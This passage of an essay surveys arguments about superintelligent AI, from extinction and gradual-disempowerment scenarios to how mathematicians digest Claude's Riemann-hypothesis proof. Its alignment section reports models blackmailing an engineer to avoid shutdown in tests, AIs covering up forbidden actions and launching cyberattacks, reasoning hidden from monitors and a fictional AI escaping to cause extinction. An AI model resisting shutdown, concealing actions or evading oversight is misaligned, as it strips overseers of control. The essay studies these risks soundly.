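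Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of caring. Even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy, because they don't treat other people's lives as just one possible use of matter. He concedes that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would not spare us. So the dispute is over whether AIs will have anything like human scruples. Greenblatt thinks weak scruples are fairly likely to appear by default, as they did in humans. His critics reply that he is generalizing from humans alone.

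That example isn't wholly reassuring either. Hinton remarked in Tenerife that people consider themselves cleverer than chickens and so give them no rights. Many people care a little about chickens, and some countries have banned the smallest cages, but people still kill more than 70 billion chickens a year for food. Slight goodwill protects an animal only when nobody has much to gain from harming it. An AI would presumably not want to eat people, but Greenblatt lists other situations in which slight goodwill would fail. The AI might be impatient, or racing against other AIs that would overtake it if it paused, or it might never get round to something it cared so little about.

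Soares doubts that slight goodwill from an AI would take a form people could live with. He and Yudkowsky argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that an AI's preferences would interfere with one another. People who want to conserve nature might still eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to conserve humanity might similarly want to alter us. It might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the moral standards of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Soares thinks that making an AI care about people in the right way, even a tiny bit, is almost as hard as solving alignment completely.

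This is a strong argument against expecting a good future from an AI that cares about us only by accident, but a weaker one for expecting everyone to die. Greenblatt asks what people would do if they met aliens who wanted to stay on their planet and not become computers. He thinks people would probably leave them alone, without first having to work out what was good for them in any deep sense. You can respect someone's clearly stated wish not to die without a complete theory of their welfare.

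An AI with no goodwill toward people might still spare them to protect its reputation. One commenter on *The Sun is big* asks whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if other billionaires would hear about it. They might stop trusting him. Similarly, an AI that expected to meet other superintelligences in space might want to show that it doesn't betray those who helped it. Another commenter replies that those superintelligences might see people as no more than a type of rock, in which case destroying them wouldn't hurt the AI's reputation.

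Greenblatt suggests that aliens might even offer the AI something in exchange for people's safety. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) discusses a stranger possibility, in which the AI can't be sure that its world is real. Some civilization that kept control of its own AI might be running simulations of AIs that believe they have won, and rewarding the ones that spare people. If sparing people takes a billionth of the AI's resources, even a small chance of a larger reward would make it worthwhile.

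Soares grants that aliens, if they exist, might buy stored copies of people's brains, but he doesn't think this should comfort anyone. The aliens might keep the copies frozen or put people in a zoo. If the AI is in a simulation, whoever runs it could just as easily reward something other than mercy, and the AI would have to guess what they wanted.

### Living in a world that AI runs

People might survive but live very differently. Greenblatt points out that an AI with very little goodwill could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, because either might take fewer resources than preserving Earth. Even a kinder AI would leave people with little say. According to BetaKit, Hinton said in a slide that a motherly AI would want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". Individuals might have more freedom than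 they do today, but their choices would no longer affect the course of civilization.

Ted Chiang's short story "Catching Crumbs from the Table" (2000) imagines science after genetically enhanced people called metahumans have surpassed ordinary scientists. Machines could play the same part. The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that last received original research 25 years earlier. Metahumans now make all the discoveries and share them in a form that ordinary people can't take in. Human scientists translate what they can and take apart metahuman inventions to see how they work. Nobody mistreats them, but they accept that they will probably never add anything new. The editorial encourages its readers by reminding them that people no cleverer than they are invented the technology that made metahumans possible.

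Chiang's scientists still understand some things, and their work sounds much like that of historians, who also study others' achievements. But they can no longer be the first to discover something. A scientist driven by curiosity might be happier than ever with so many answers to study, while one who wanted to cure a disease would find that the metahumans had already cured it.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) takes up this second kind of loss. He assumes that all has gone well and asks what people would do once machines could do everything better. Losing paid work is the easier problem, since children and retired people often live well without it. He worries more about what people now do in their free time. There would be little point in going to the gym if a pill could keep you fit, or in studying if a machine could put the knowledge into your brain. Even parents might wonder whether a robot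 would comfort their child better.

He replies that people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could also adopt goals that only their own efforts would satisfy. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she wants to get it there with a club. Similarly, a mathematician could spend years looking for a proof that an AI had found long ago. If she succeeded, she would understand the proof as well as if she had been the first to find it.

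Bostrom also thinks some purposes would survive without anyone having to invent them, because they depend on who carries them out. If you promised your grandmother you would look after her garden, a robot couldn't keep that promise for you, even if it grew better roses.

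## The case that being surpassed ends in extinction or loss of control

*Deep Utopia* assumes that all goes well, but many writers on AI doubt that it will. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of civilization even if no AI ever turned against them. The two arguments share few premises, so a good answer to one may not answer the other.

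### Aims that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares begin by pointing out that engineers grow an AI by training it, rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 2*, points out that many of the assumptions people make about their own inventions therefore don't hold for AI.

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which no engineer picks. A training program shows the model some text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. If a weight is 2.00 and the error rises by 3 for each unit the weight increases, a program with a step size of 0.01 changes the weight to 2.00 − 0.01 × 3 = 1.97. The program repeats this process an enormous number of times. Later training adjusts the weights in much the same way, but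 rewards helpful and honest answers.

Training therefore finds weights that produce good behaviour during training, but many different aims could produce that behaviour, just as an employee may avoid stealing out of honesty or because there are cameras. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. People ended up wanting sweet food and sex, and later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Nobody could have seen how far people's aims differed from what evolution had selected for until people had the technology to pursue one without the other. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar gap to appear once an AI has options it never had in training.

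But evolution couldn't look ahead, while developers can examine a model, find a fault and retrain it. Developers also start with a system closer to a human mind than many people expected. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), nobody knew how to teach human values to a system like AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Language models learn about those values from human writing. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that they now understand human values "fairly innately". He quit his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough.

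Yudkowsky and Soares reply that understanding people's values is different from sharing them. A con artist, for example, can understand honesty very well without being honest. They are right, but this shows only that an AI might not share our values. Experiments are needed to find out whether training can make it share them.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that aims to automate work, complain that the book offers little evidence of this kind. The book argues that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details aren't, just as anyone can tell that an ice cube will melt in hot water without tracking its molecules. According to AI Frontiers' summary (2025), it treats loss of control to superhuman AI as one of these "easy calls". But people are confident that ice will melt because they have seen it happen many times, and nobody has observed a superintelligence.

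### What developers can now shape

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested how well good behaviour carries over to new situations. They put older Claude models into fictional dilemmas where the AI could reach its goal by acting unethically, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also gave ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

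The most efficient training data looked quite different from the test. In these examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. They worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger made up of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. This counts against the evolution analogy, because the AI applied what it had learned about advising people to its own conduct.

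Other results support Yudkowsky and Soares. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the blackmail test, it almost never resorted to blackmail on that test, which on its own would have suggested the problem was solved. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. That gives developers another way to shape an AI, but it also confirms that the same good behaviour in training can lead to different aims.

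Reports from the end of 2026 are more worrying. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He says Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Catching them by reading their written reasoning is also becoming harder, because the newest models can work out more without writing it down. Lindsey's account is compatible with Kutasov's results, because developers can often fix a failure they have found and studied even as more capable models fail in new ways.

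Tests also become less reliable when a model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI also found that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so a test can make a model look worse than it is as well as better.

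In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes that most current models are "pretty well aligned" but that he is still very worried about future ones. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, since training shapes the conduct of today's AI better than the evolution analogy would suggest, but nobody has tested it on an AI that could defeat its makers. Kutasov and colleagues themselves call aligning superintelligent models "still an unsolved problem".

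### From strange aims to catastrophe

An AI with strange aims could still be harmless, so Yudkowsky and Soares need the further premise that almost any aim gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from interfering. An AI that wanted to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and it couldn't prove any if somebody switched it off. It could kill people without hating them, and it would leave them even a little sunlight only if it cared whether they lived.

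Modest aims may not be much safer. Suppose an AI wants only to protect one painting for a century, and each robot guard has an independent 1 percent chance of failing. The chance of losing the painting is 1 percent with one guard, 0.01 percent with two, and 0.0001 percent with three. A fourth guard would lower it slightly more, so an AI that cared about nothing else would always have a reason to build another. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a trained AI to have many preferences, and just one that more resources could always help satisfy would give it a reason to keep acquiring them.

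In "How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. It only has to refuse to seize power in any situation where it could succeed, as an accountant with very odd tastes might still never consider stealing from a client. This is much easier than giving an AI a complete and correct set of human values.

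In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers have to hit this target without a realistic test, because they can study an AI only while it is too weak to take over and then have to rely on what they learned when it is strong enough. The book compares this with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve if it fails in flight. The comparison fits an AI that becomes powerful suddenly, but if AI improves gradually, developers may get many chances to watch slightly weaker systems misbehave.

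### Why people might lose

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. It could think faster than people, copy itself and understand them better than they understand it. Its methods might surprise them, as Spanish guns surprised the Aztecs in 1519.

The book illustrates this with a story about an AI called Sable, whose makers run it overnight on famous mathematical problems. Sable reasons in a form they can't read, secretly plans its escape and eventually causes human extinction. In 2026 AI did solve famous mathematical problems and no takeover followed, but this is weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who offer the story as only one way things might go.

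Garriga-Alonso gives a better reason to doubt that people would lose. He argues that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because training one takes a lot of capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth. People could then fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. They could also use the previous year's AI to help monitor the newest one.

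This defence works only if people act on what they learn before AI gets much stronger. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, also wants to use well-behaved AIs to keep dangerous ones in check. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he thinks this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that on the current path people would quickly lose control. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that the monitoring AIs come from the same kind of training, so people can't be sure of their aims either.

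This argument depends on people not understanding the AI. If they could tell what it was aiming for, they could refuse to run a dangerous one, and if they could foresee its methods, they could block them. Even if people were capable of understanding the AI's concepts, they might not have time to, just as the Aztecs could have learned how guns worked but didn't have time.

Progress in interpreting AI systems could therefore undermine the argument. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire reported in October 2026 that language models are far easier to interpret than most researchers believed. In a preliminary audit of one model, he estimated that about 90 percent of the units he examined each had one main job. In *I Can See Everything* (2026), Mowshowitz considers this an important advance but doesn't think it means alignment will soon be solved. Someone who knew what every unit in a model did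 might still misjudge why the model acted as it did.

People could also respond to their own ignorance by not building the AI at all. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that anyone who decides to deploy a powerful AI should first list what they don't understand about it and say whether that matters. They tested the method on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and concluded that if people can't understand highly advanced AI, that may itself be useful to know. A company that took this seriously might cancel a launch, though it would have to accept that a competitor might go ahead.

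### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need people to function. People also steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. If AI supplied the labour and judgement, much of the pressure to serve people would disappear, and people's deliberate choices might carry less weight. The argument doesn't assume that AI will have bad aims or plot against anyone.

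In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumers do about 70 percent of the spending. Most people have money because companies need their work, and that money gives companies a reason to make what people want. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) imagines the owner of a hammer company who learns that robots can make hammers far faster than her workers. If she keeps her workers, a competitor with robots may put her out of business. If every employer faces the same choice, workers lose their wages and their influence over what companies make.

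Culture depends on people too. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, which limited how much harm it could do. If AIs wrote and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could survive without any human followers.

Each area could also weaken the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money lobbying against rules that would slow them down and persuading the public that replacement is good. With weaker rules, they can replace more workers, which gives them more money to spend.

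### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Modern governments depend on taxing their citizens. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so the government has a financial interest in people being educated, healthy and employed. If most income came from AI companies' profits, the government could tax those instead, and it would have less financial reason to pay for schools and hospitals. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, whose governments rely on oil or similar revenue. These governments can tax people lightly, take little notice of them, and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

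Governments also need people to carry out their orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Automated forces would carry out such an order unless someone had designed them to refuse it. AI surveillance could also let a government stop protests before they began, and a general strike would achieve little if people no longer did the work.

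Courts and officials might still offer some protection, but AI could take over much of their work too. Citizens would keep the right to vote, but their government would no longer need their taxes, obedience or labour, and it might be paying most of them an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the government would then have economic power over its voters, instead of the other way round.

At this stage people could still be comfortable, and many might be richer than they are now. But Kulveit and colleagues think AI-run businesses might later outbid people for land and energy until many couldn't afford food, and a government that didn't need people would have little reason to step in. Gradual disempowerment could then end in extinction without anyone planning it.

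Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway struck oil in 1969 and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it already had strong institutions. Its example suggests that a democracy can survive when its government gains a large income that doesn't come from its citizens' work. But Norway's government still relies on its citizens to pay high taxes, staff the ministries and serve in the army, so we can't infer from Norway what would happen if a government stopped needing its citizens for anything.

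### Shares, votes and AI advisers

People might keep their influence by owning the AI, but ownership is worth something only while somebody enforces property rights. Every citizen could hold shares in AI companies, or a public fund could hold them on everyone's behalf, and profits would then replace wages. Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* (2026) argues that even if everyone owned an equal share of the AI in the economy, an automated army would still have to take orders from someone. If that person was the president, he could stage a coup whenever he liked and then take over everyone else's AI.

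Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet governments treat them rather well, largely because so many of them vote. This is a real difficulty for Kulveit and colleagues, because it shows that people can have political influence without being economically useful. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on younger workers and soldiers, most of whom have parents and expect to grow old themselves. A government that cancelled elections would have to face those workers and soldiers as well as the pensioners.

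AI advisers could help people defend their interests. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants people to keep making political decisions, with AI helping them find common ground and reach compromises, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* (2026). Companies or officials would find it harder to mislead people if everyone had a loyal and very capable adviser.

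Kulveit and colleagues reply that loyal AI isn't enough. Suppose two hammer companies each make $10 million a year while both keep their workers. If only one automates, it makes $15 million and the other makes $2 million. If both automate, each makes $6 million, because unemployed people buy fewer hammers. Each company makes more by automating whether the other keeps its workers ($15 million instead of $10 million) or automates too ($6 million instead of $2 million). Two perfectly loyal advisers would therefore both recommend automating, leaving both companies and their workers worse off than before.

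The advisers could also suggest a binding agreement in which neither company automates, or both do so slowly. Amodei has in mind AI helping people reach such agreements, and it might be very good at this. But the agreement would have to cover every serious competitor, including those in other countries, and people would need to make it while they still had something to bargain with.

Astral Codex Ten suggests a more radical solution, in which well-aligned AIs hold positions of power themselves and stop any person from becoming a tyrant. Amodei calls turning government over to AI "a bad idea" because he thinks people should govern themselves even if someone else could do it more efficiently. Mowshowitz dislikes the idea too, but he thinks every other plan for living with superintelligence is worse or unstable, and that the only real alternative is not to build it. Even if people lived well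 under well-aligned AIs, as they might, people would still have lost control.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes things worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, and he thinks any realistic forecast has to allow for this. Just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that ruins a healthy bank, the expectation of superintelligence could cause political upheaval before anyone builds it, which Jedlička calls a social singularity.

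His criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They think resistance might fail because companies and governments that resisted would fall behind those that didn't. But history suggests this pressure is less reliable than they assume. Unions and voters forced governments to limit working hours and ban child labour, even though factory owners said the rules would ruin them.

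Those workers won because factories stood idle when they went on strike. People could use the same power against AI, but only while employers and governments still need them, so timing may matter most. Jedlička, too, expects the spread of AI to bring serious social conflict.

All of this could happen even if people understood AI completely, since a cheap, capable and transparent AI could still replace workers and soldiers. If people couldn't understand it, the process would be faster and harder to reverse. If an AI refused someone a pension for reasons no official could follow, officials might have to ask another AI to review the decision. If AI also wrote the pension laws, voters might not be able to tell which politician to blame.

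## Do people come to understand what AI discovers?

People may not understand an AI's discovery on the day it appears but may still catch up later. How well and how fast they catch up determines how often they will have to rely on reasoning they can't follow. The best test so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians began trying to understand it within hours of its release.

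### A proof without an explanation

The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, the Zagreb mathematician Siniša Slijepčević explains that people have known since the end of the nineteenth century roughly how many primes lie below any number n. The hypothesis is about how rough that estimate is. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard refined formula gives 38,263 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of n, which for a trillion is a million.

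On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, he began serious work on 6 October and had the proof on 16 November. He published it without an accompanying paper, as 17,374,215 lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. By the next day volunteers had run the code through several independent checkers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the code but leaves the proof's new ideas for others to explain.

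Alpöge couldn't explain all of them himself. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how he chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler problem he already understood. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". He warned that his own summary of Claude's part of the argument "might make zero sense".

Many mathematicians were therefore both delighted and frustrated. Hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis, so they learned little from finding out that it was true. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard of Oxford said. In a March interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Tao had explained that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between two old kinds.

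Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. The number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026) in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, disagrees and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He argues that a proof used to exist only if its author understood it, but that this is no longer true. "Now the work on RH can begin," he writes, comparing Alpöge to someone who has found a book in an enormous library and taken it off the shelf, so that everyone can now try to read it.

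The separation isn't entirely new. One of Calegari's readers points out that nobody understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof's thousands of pages over several decades. But whoever wrote each part understood it, whereas perhaps no human had read some parts of Alpöge's proof when he released it.

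A mathematician who decided to read the code would need a long career. At ten seconds a line and 2,000 working hours a year,

17,374,215 lines × 10 s ≈ 174 million s ≈ 48,300 hours ≈ 24 years.

The fastest checker that HeadTopics mentions took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

The 17 million lines of code are real, but the page count given in many reports began as a joke by Alpöge. He had written that a version in ordinary mathematical prose came to more than 250,000 pages, and Nautilus and MeteoWeb both repeated the figure as fact. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he explains that he finds large numbers extremely funny and hadn't expected anyone to take this one literally.

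### Was the proof deep, or only long?

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions made with Claude. Techno-Science reports that one has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, while the other has about 76,000 lines, not counting comments and blank lines. Both prove the same results as the original. At ten seconds a line, reading the compact version would take about 210 hours, or just over five weeks of full-time work.

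The proof shrank by a factor of about 230 in five days, so it was not one of those that have to be long. Alpöge had already admitted that the code was "full of garbage obviously" and that he had let it run long. Nobody knows how short the shortest proof is, and Alpöge expects his to become much simpler still.

AI-assisted proofs needn't be unreadable either. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three results by how well people had "digested" them. Alpöge and his collaborators announced all three on the same day, and all three relied heavily on AI. The first, about an idealized fluid without friction, came with a proof written for people. The second, about a fluid with friction, came with a paper that was just about readable and had a broadly clear strategy. The proof of the third, about the Generalized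 Riemann Hypothesis, came only as code.

But five weeks of reading would not be enough to understand even the compact version. Slijepčević thinks a professional mathematician could now read and check the entire argument, but that it would probably take several years. He means a written account, which is easier to read than code. The difference between five weeks and several years gives a rough idea of how much extra work it takes to understand what each line is for.

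Most of the proof's difficulty is in one estimate. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated online atlas of the argument, separates this estimate from two steps of a familiar kind that derive the hypothesis from it. People understood the familiar steps first.

Those steps begin with Riemann's discovery that the error in the count of primes is a sum of waves, one for each zero of a certain function (a zero is an input where the function equals 0). Each zero has a number β attached to it, and the height of its wave grows like x^β as you count up to larger x. The hypothesis says that β is exactly 1/2 for every zero that matters, so no wave grows faster than √x. If one zero had β = 0.6, its wave would be x^0.6 ÷ x^0.5 = x^0.1 times as high as √x, which is ten billion times as high when x is 10^100. Showing that the error never rises far above √x would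 therefore rule out any such zero and prove the hypothesis.

On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, posted a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, that proves a version of this step. According to MeteoWeb, she takes a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. If the total up to T⁴ never grows much faster than T², the square root of T⁴, the Riemann hypothesis is true. A single zero in the wrong place would eventually push the total over that limit, even when it is sampled only at fourth powers.

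Holtz relies on the code for the hard estimate, that the total stays under the limit, and doesn't prove it in her note. So a reader who finishes the six pages can explain why the estimate would settle the question but doesn't know why the estimate is true.

Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, has gone further into the hard part in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and a 265-page version the day after that. The longer version breaks the main inequality into thirteen simpler statements but doesn't prove any of them outright. According to Root.cz, a central idea in his account is to build mathematical objects that are divisible by a great deal and yet can't be very large. A much simpler example shows why these two properties conflict. A positive whole number divisible by 1,000 can't be smaller than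 1,000, so a number that is both divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 can't be positive.

To build those objects, the proof uses theta lifts, which mathematicians had used for decades to turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed chaining about √x of them together, or about a million when x is a trillion. Slijepčević says that at least ten accounts of the proof appeared within a day, but that they covered only the most superficial 15 to 20 percent of it. He says his team had to work through the underlying construction, the "theta tower", layer by layer, and he thinks the most valuable ideas are probably in the deepest layers.

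The proof seems to have been both deep and far too long. The excess length was removed within days. The deep ideas are taking longer to understand, though two weeks is very little time in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling them to take years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

The deep part also consists of things people invented. Ana Caraiani, a number theorist at Imperial College London, calls the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it depends on "all the beautiful structures we have built" (printed in Russian in Vedomosti's summary of an *FT* report). When Slijepčević's team worked through the code, they recognized results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, in some of the key steps, although neither name appears in the code. This is poor evidence for cognitive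 closure. If Claude had needed a concept that people can't form, the experts would presumably have got stuck on it, but so far they report difficulty only with the amount of material and how it fits together.

### AI did much of the explaining

Sernau's team shortened the proof with Claude. Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude and two other AI systems, Codex and Gemini, and Holtz had help from ChatGPT. In Zagreb, several dozen AI agents spent four days on the hardest part, while mathematicians wrote hundreds of prompts to keep them on track. Root.cz describes two more accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, that were written with extensive help from AI and that no independent person had fully reviewed. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), an interactive introduction for the general public, has the byline "Fable 5.2 at the behest of Casey W. Dunn".

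This could be good news. If AI can both make discoveries and explain them, people have a tireless tutor whose explanations will improve as AI does. This is roughly what Deutsch would hope for. A computer could also confirm that each of Sernau's shorter versions still proved the same theorems, a safeguard that most explanations lack.

Checking a proof by computer doesn't verify the prose explanation of it, so an AI can write a fluent account that doesn't match the proof. The written and computer-checked versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, for example, turned out not to match.

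Even if a thousand pages by an AI explain the theta tower perfectly, people don't understand it until someone can explain it in their own words. It is hard to say how many people can do that now. Slijepčević says that people already understand the key elements well. He is better placed to know than most, but he is also describing the success of a project he led.

Doing something new with the proof would be better evidence that people understand it. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions. The extension relies on three theorems from the literature that the computer did not check, and Root.cz notes that somebody still has to confirm that they are stated correctly. Extending a method to new cases is one mark of understanding, but AI can do that too, so the extension doesn't show that a person understands the method.

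Slijepčević has a plan that would be a clearer test. Mathematicians have several partial proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, some very elegant, each missing a piece or two. He hopes someone can use an idea from deep inside the new proof to fill one of those gaps and arrive at a proof that shows why the hypothesis is true. A mathematician who did that, and could explain why the idea worked where earlier attempts had failed, would clearly have understood something Claude found.

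People knew within a day that Alpöge's proof worked, but they are still finding out how. Human proofs can present the opposite problem, where the author understands the argument but everyone else has to wait to find out whether it works. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil about problems in it. Those readers may be wrong. Calegari points out that AI often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix.

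### What happened in Go and chess

Mathematicians compare their position with that of chess and Go players, who have lived with superhuman programs for years. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. Tristan Buckmaster, Alpöge's collaborator on fluids, called OpenAI's September result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers a comparison with Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, in March 2016. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and the match.

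Go players learned from losing to AI. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They rated each move by using a later superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice, with a smaller difference meaning a better move. The quality of professional play had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made novel moves more often, and these tended to be better than earlier novel moves.

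This doesn't prove that the players understood why the moves were good. A professional could memorize openings the program rates highly the night before a game, and the first person to play one would get credit for a new and excellent move. Because the program also scores the players' moves, they could raise their scores just by copying the kinds of moves it plays, though its ratings deserve some trust because it beats everyone. To test whether players understand, you would need to know how they do in positions they haven't studied with a program.

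The chess experiment mentioned earlier, which Been Kim worked on, was designed to test whether people can come to understand what an AI discovers (Lisa Schut and colleagues, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal activity that were associated with its choice of plan. They kept a pattern only if it appeared in AlphaZero's games in a way that human games couldn't account for, and if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples.

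They then taught the surviving concepts to four leading grandmasters, in three stages.

1. Each grandmaster tried to find the best move in a set of positions that illustrated the concepts.
2. They saw AlphaZero's moves for the same positions and studied them.
3. They tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

All four grandmasters scored higher on the new positions than on the first set, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. But each set contained only 12 to 16 positions, so the smallest improvement was one extra correct answer. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from warming up or from luck. Four people are also too few to learn much from about chess players in general.

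Even so, this is the most direct evidence that people can learn an AI's ideas, because the grandmasters had to apply what they had learned to unfamiliar positions. They did this without any explanation in words. The researchers couldn't have given one, because each concept was a pattern of numbers inside the program. The grandmasters had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common.

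AI's discoveries are easier to understand in chess than in mathematics for two reasons. An expert can take in a chess position at a glance, whereas dozens of agents needed four days to unpick the theta tower. The researchers also discarded any concept that a weaker program couldn't learn. They therefore showed that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but not what proportion. The discarded concepts might include some that no grandmaster could ever learn, or they might only have been noise.

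### A detector that took months to understand

Physicists have run into the same problem in designing experiments. Mario Krenn, who expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, worked with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari on a program that designs detectors for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space produced by events such as the collision of two black holes. The existing LIGO detectors detect these waves by sending laser light down two arms, each four kilometres long, and measuring changes in the arms' length far smaller than a proton.

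Krenn and his colleagues gave the program lasers, mirrors and other standard parts and let it arrange them in any way that made a simulated detector more sensitive. Nothing in the program favored the neat, symmetrical layouts that people like. Adhikari told *Quanta Magazine* in 2025 that the first designs looked alien, and that his team could not understand them until it had removed the clutter.

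One of the designs puzzled them for months. It had an extra three-kilometre ring in which light circulated before reaching the detector's output. The team eventually concluded that the ring was probably reducing quantum noise, by a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 percent more sensitive if its builders had known about the idea from the start. A detector that can sense sources 10 percent farther away covers 1.1³ ≈ 1.33 times as much space, so it would pick up about a third more collisions.

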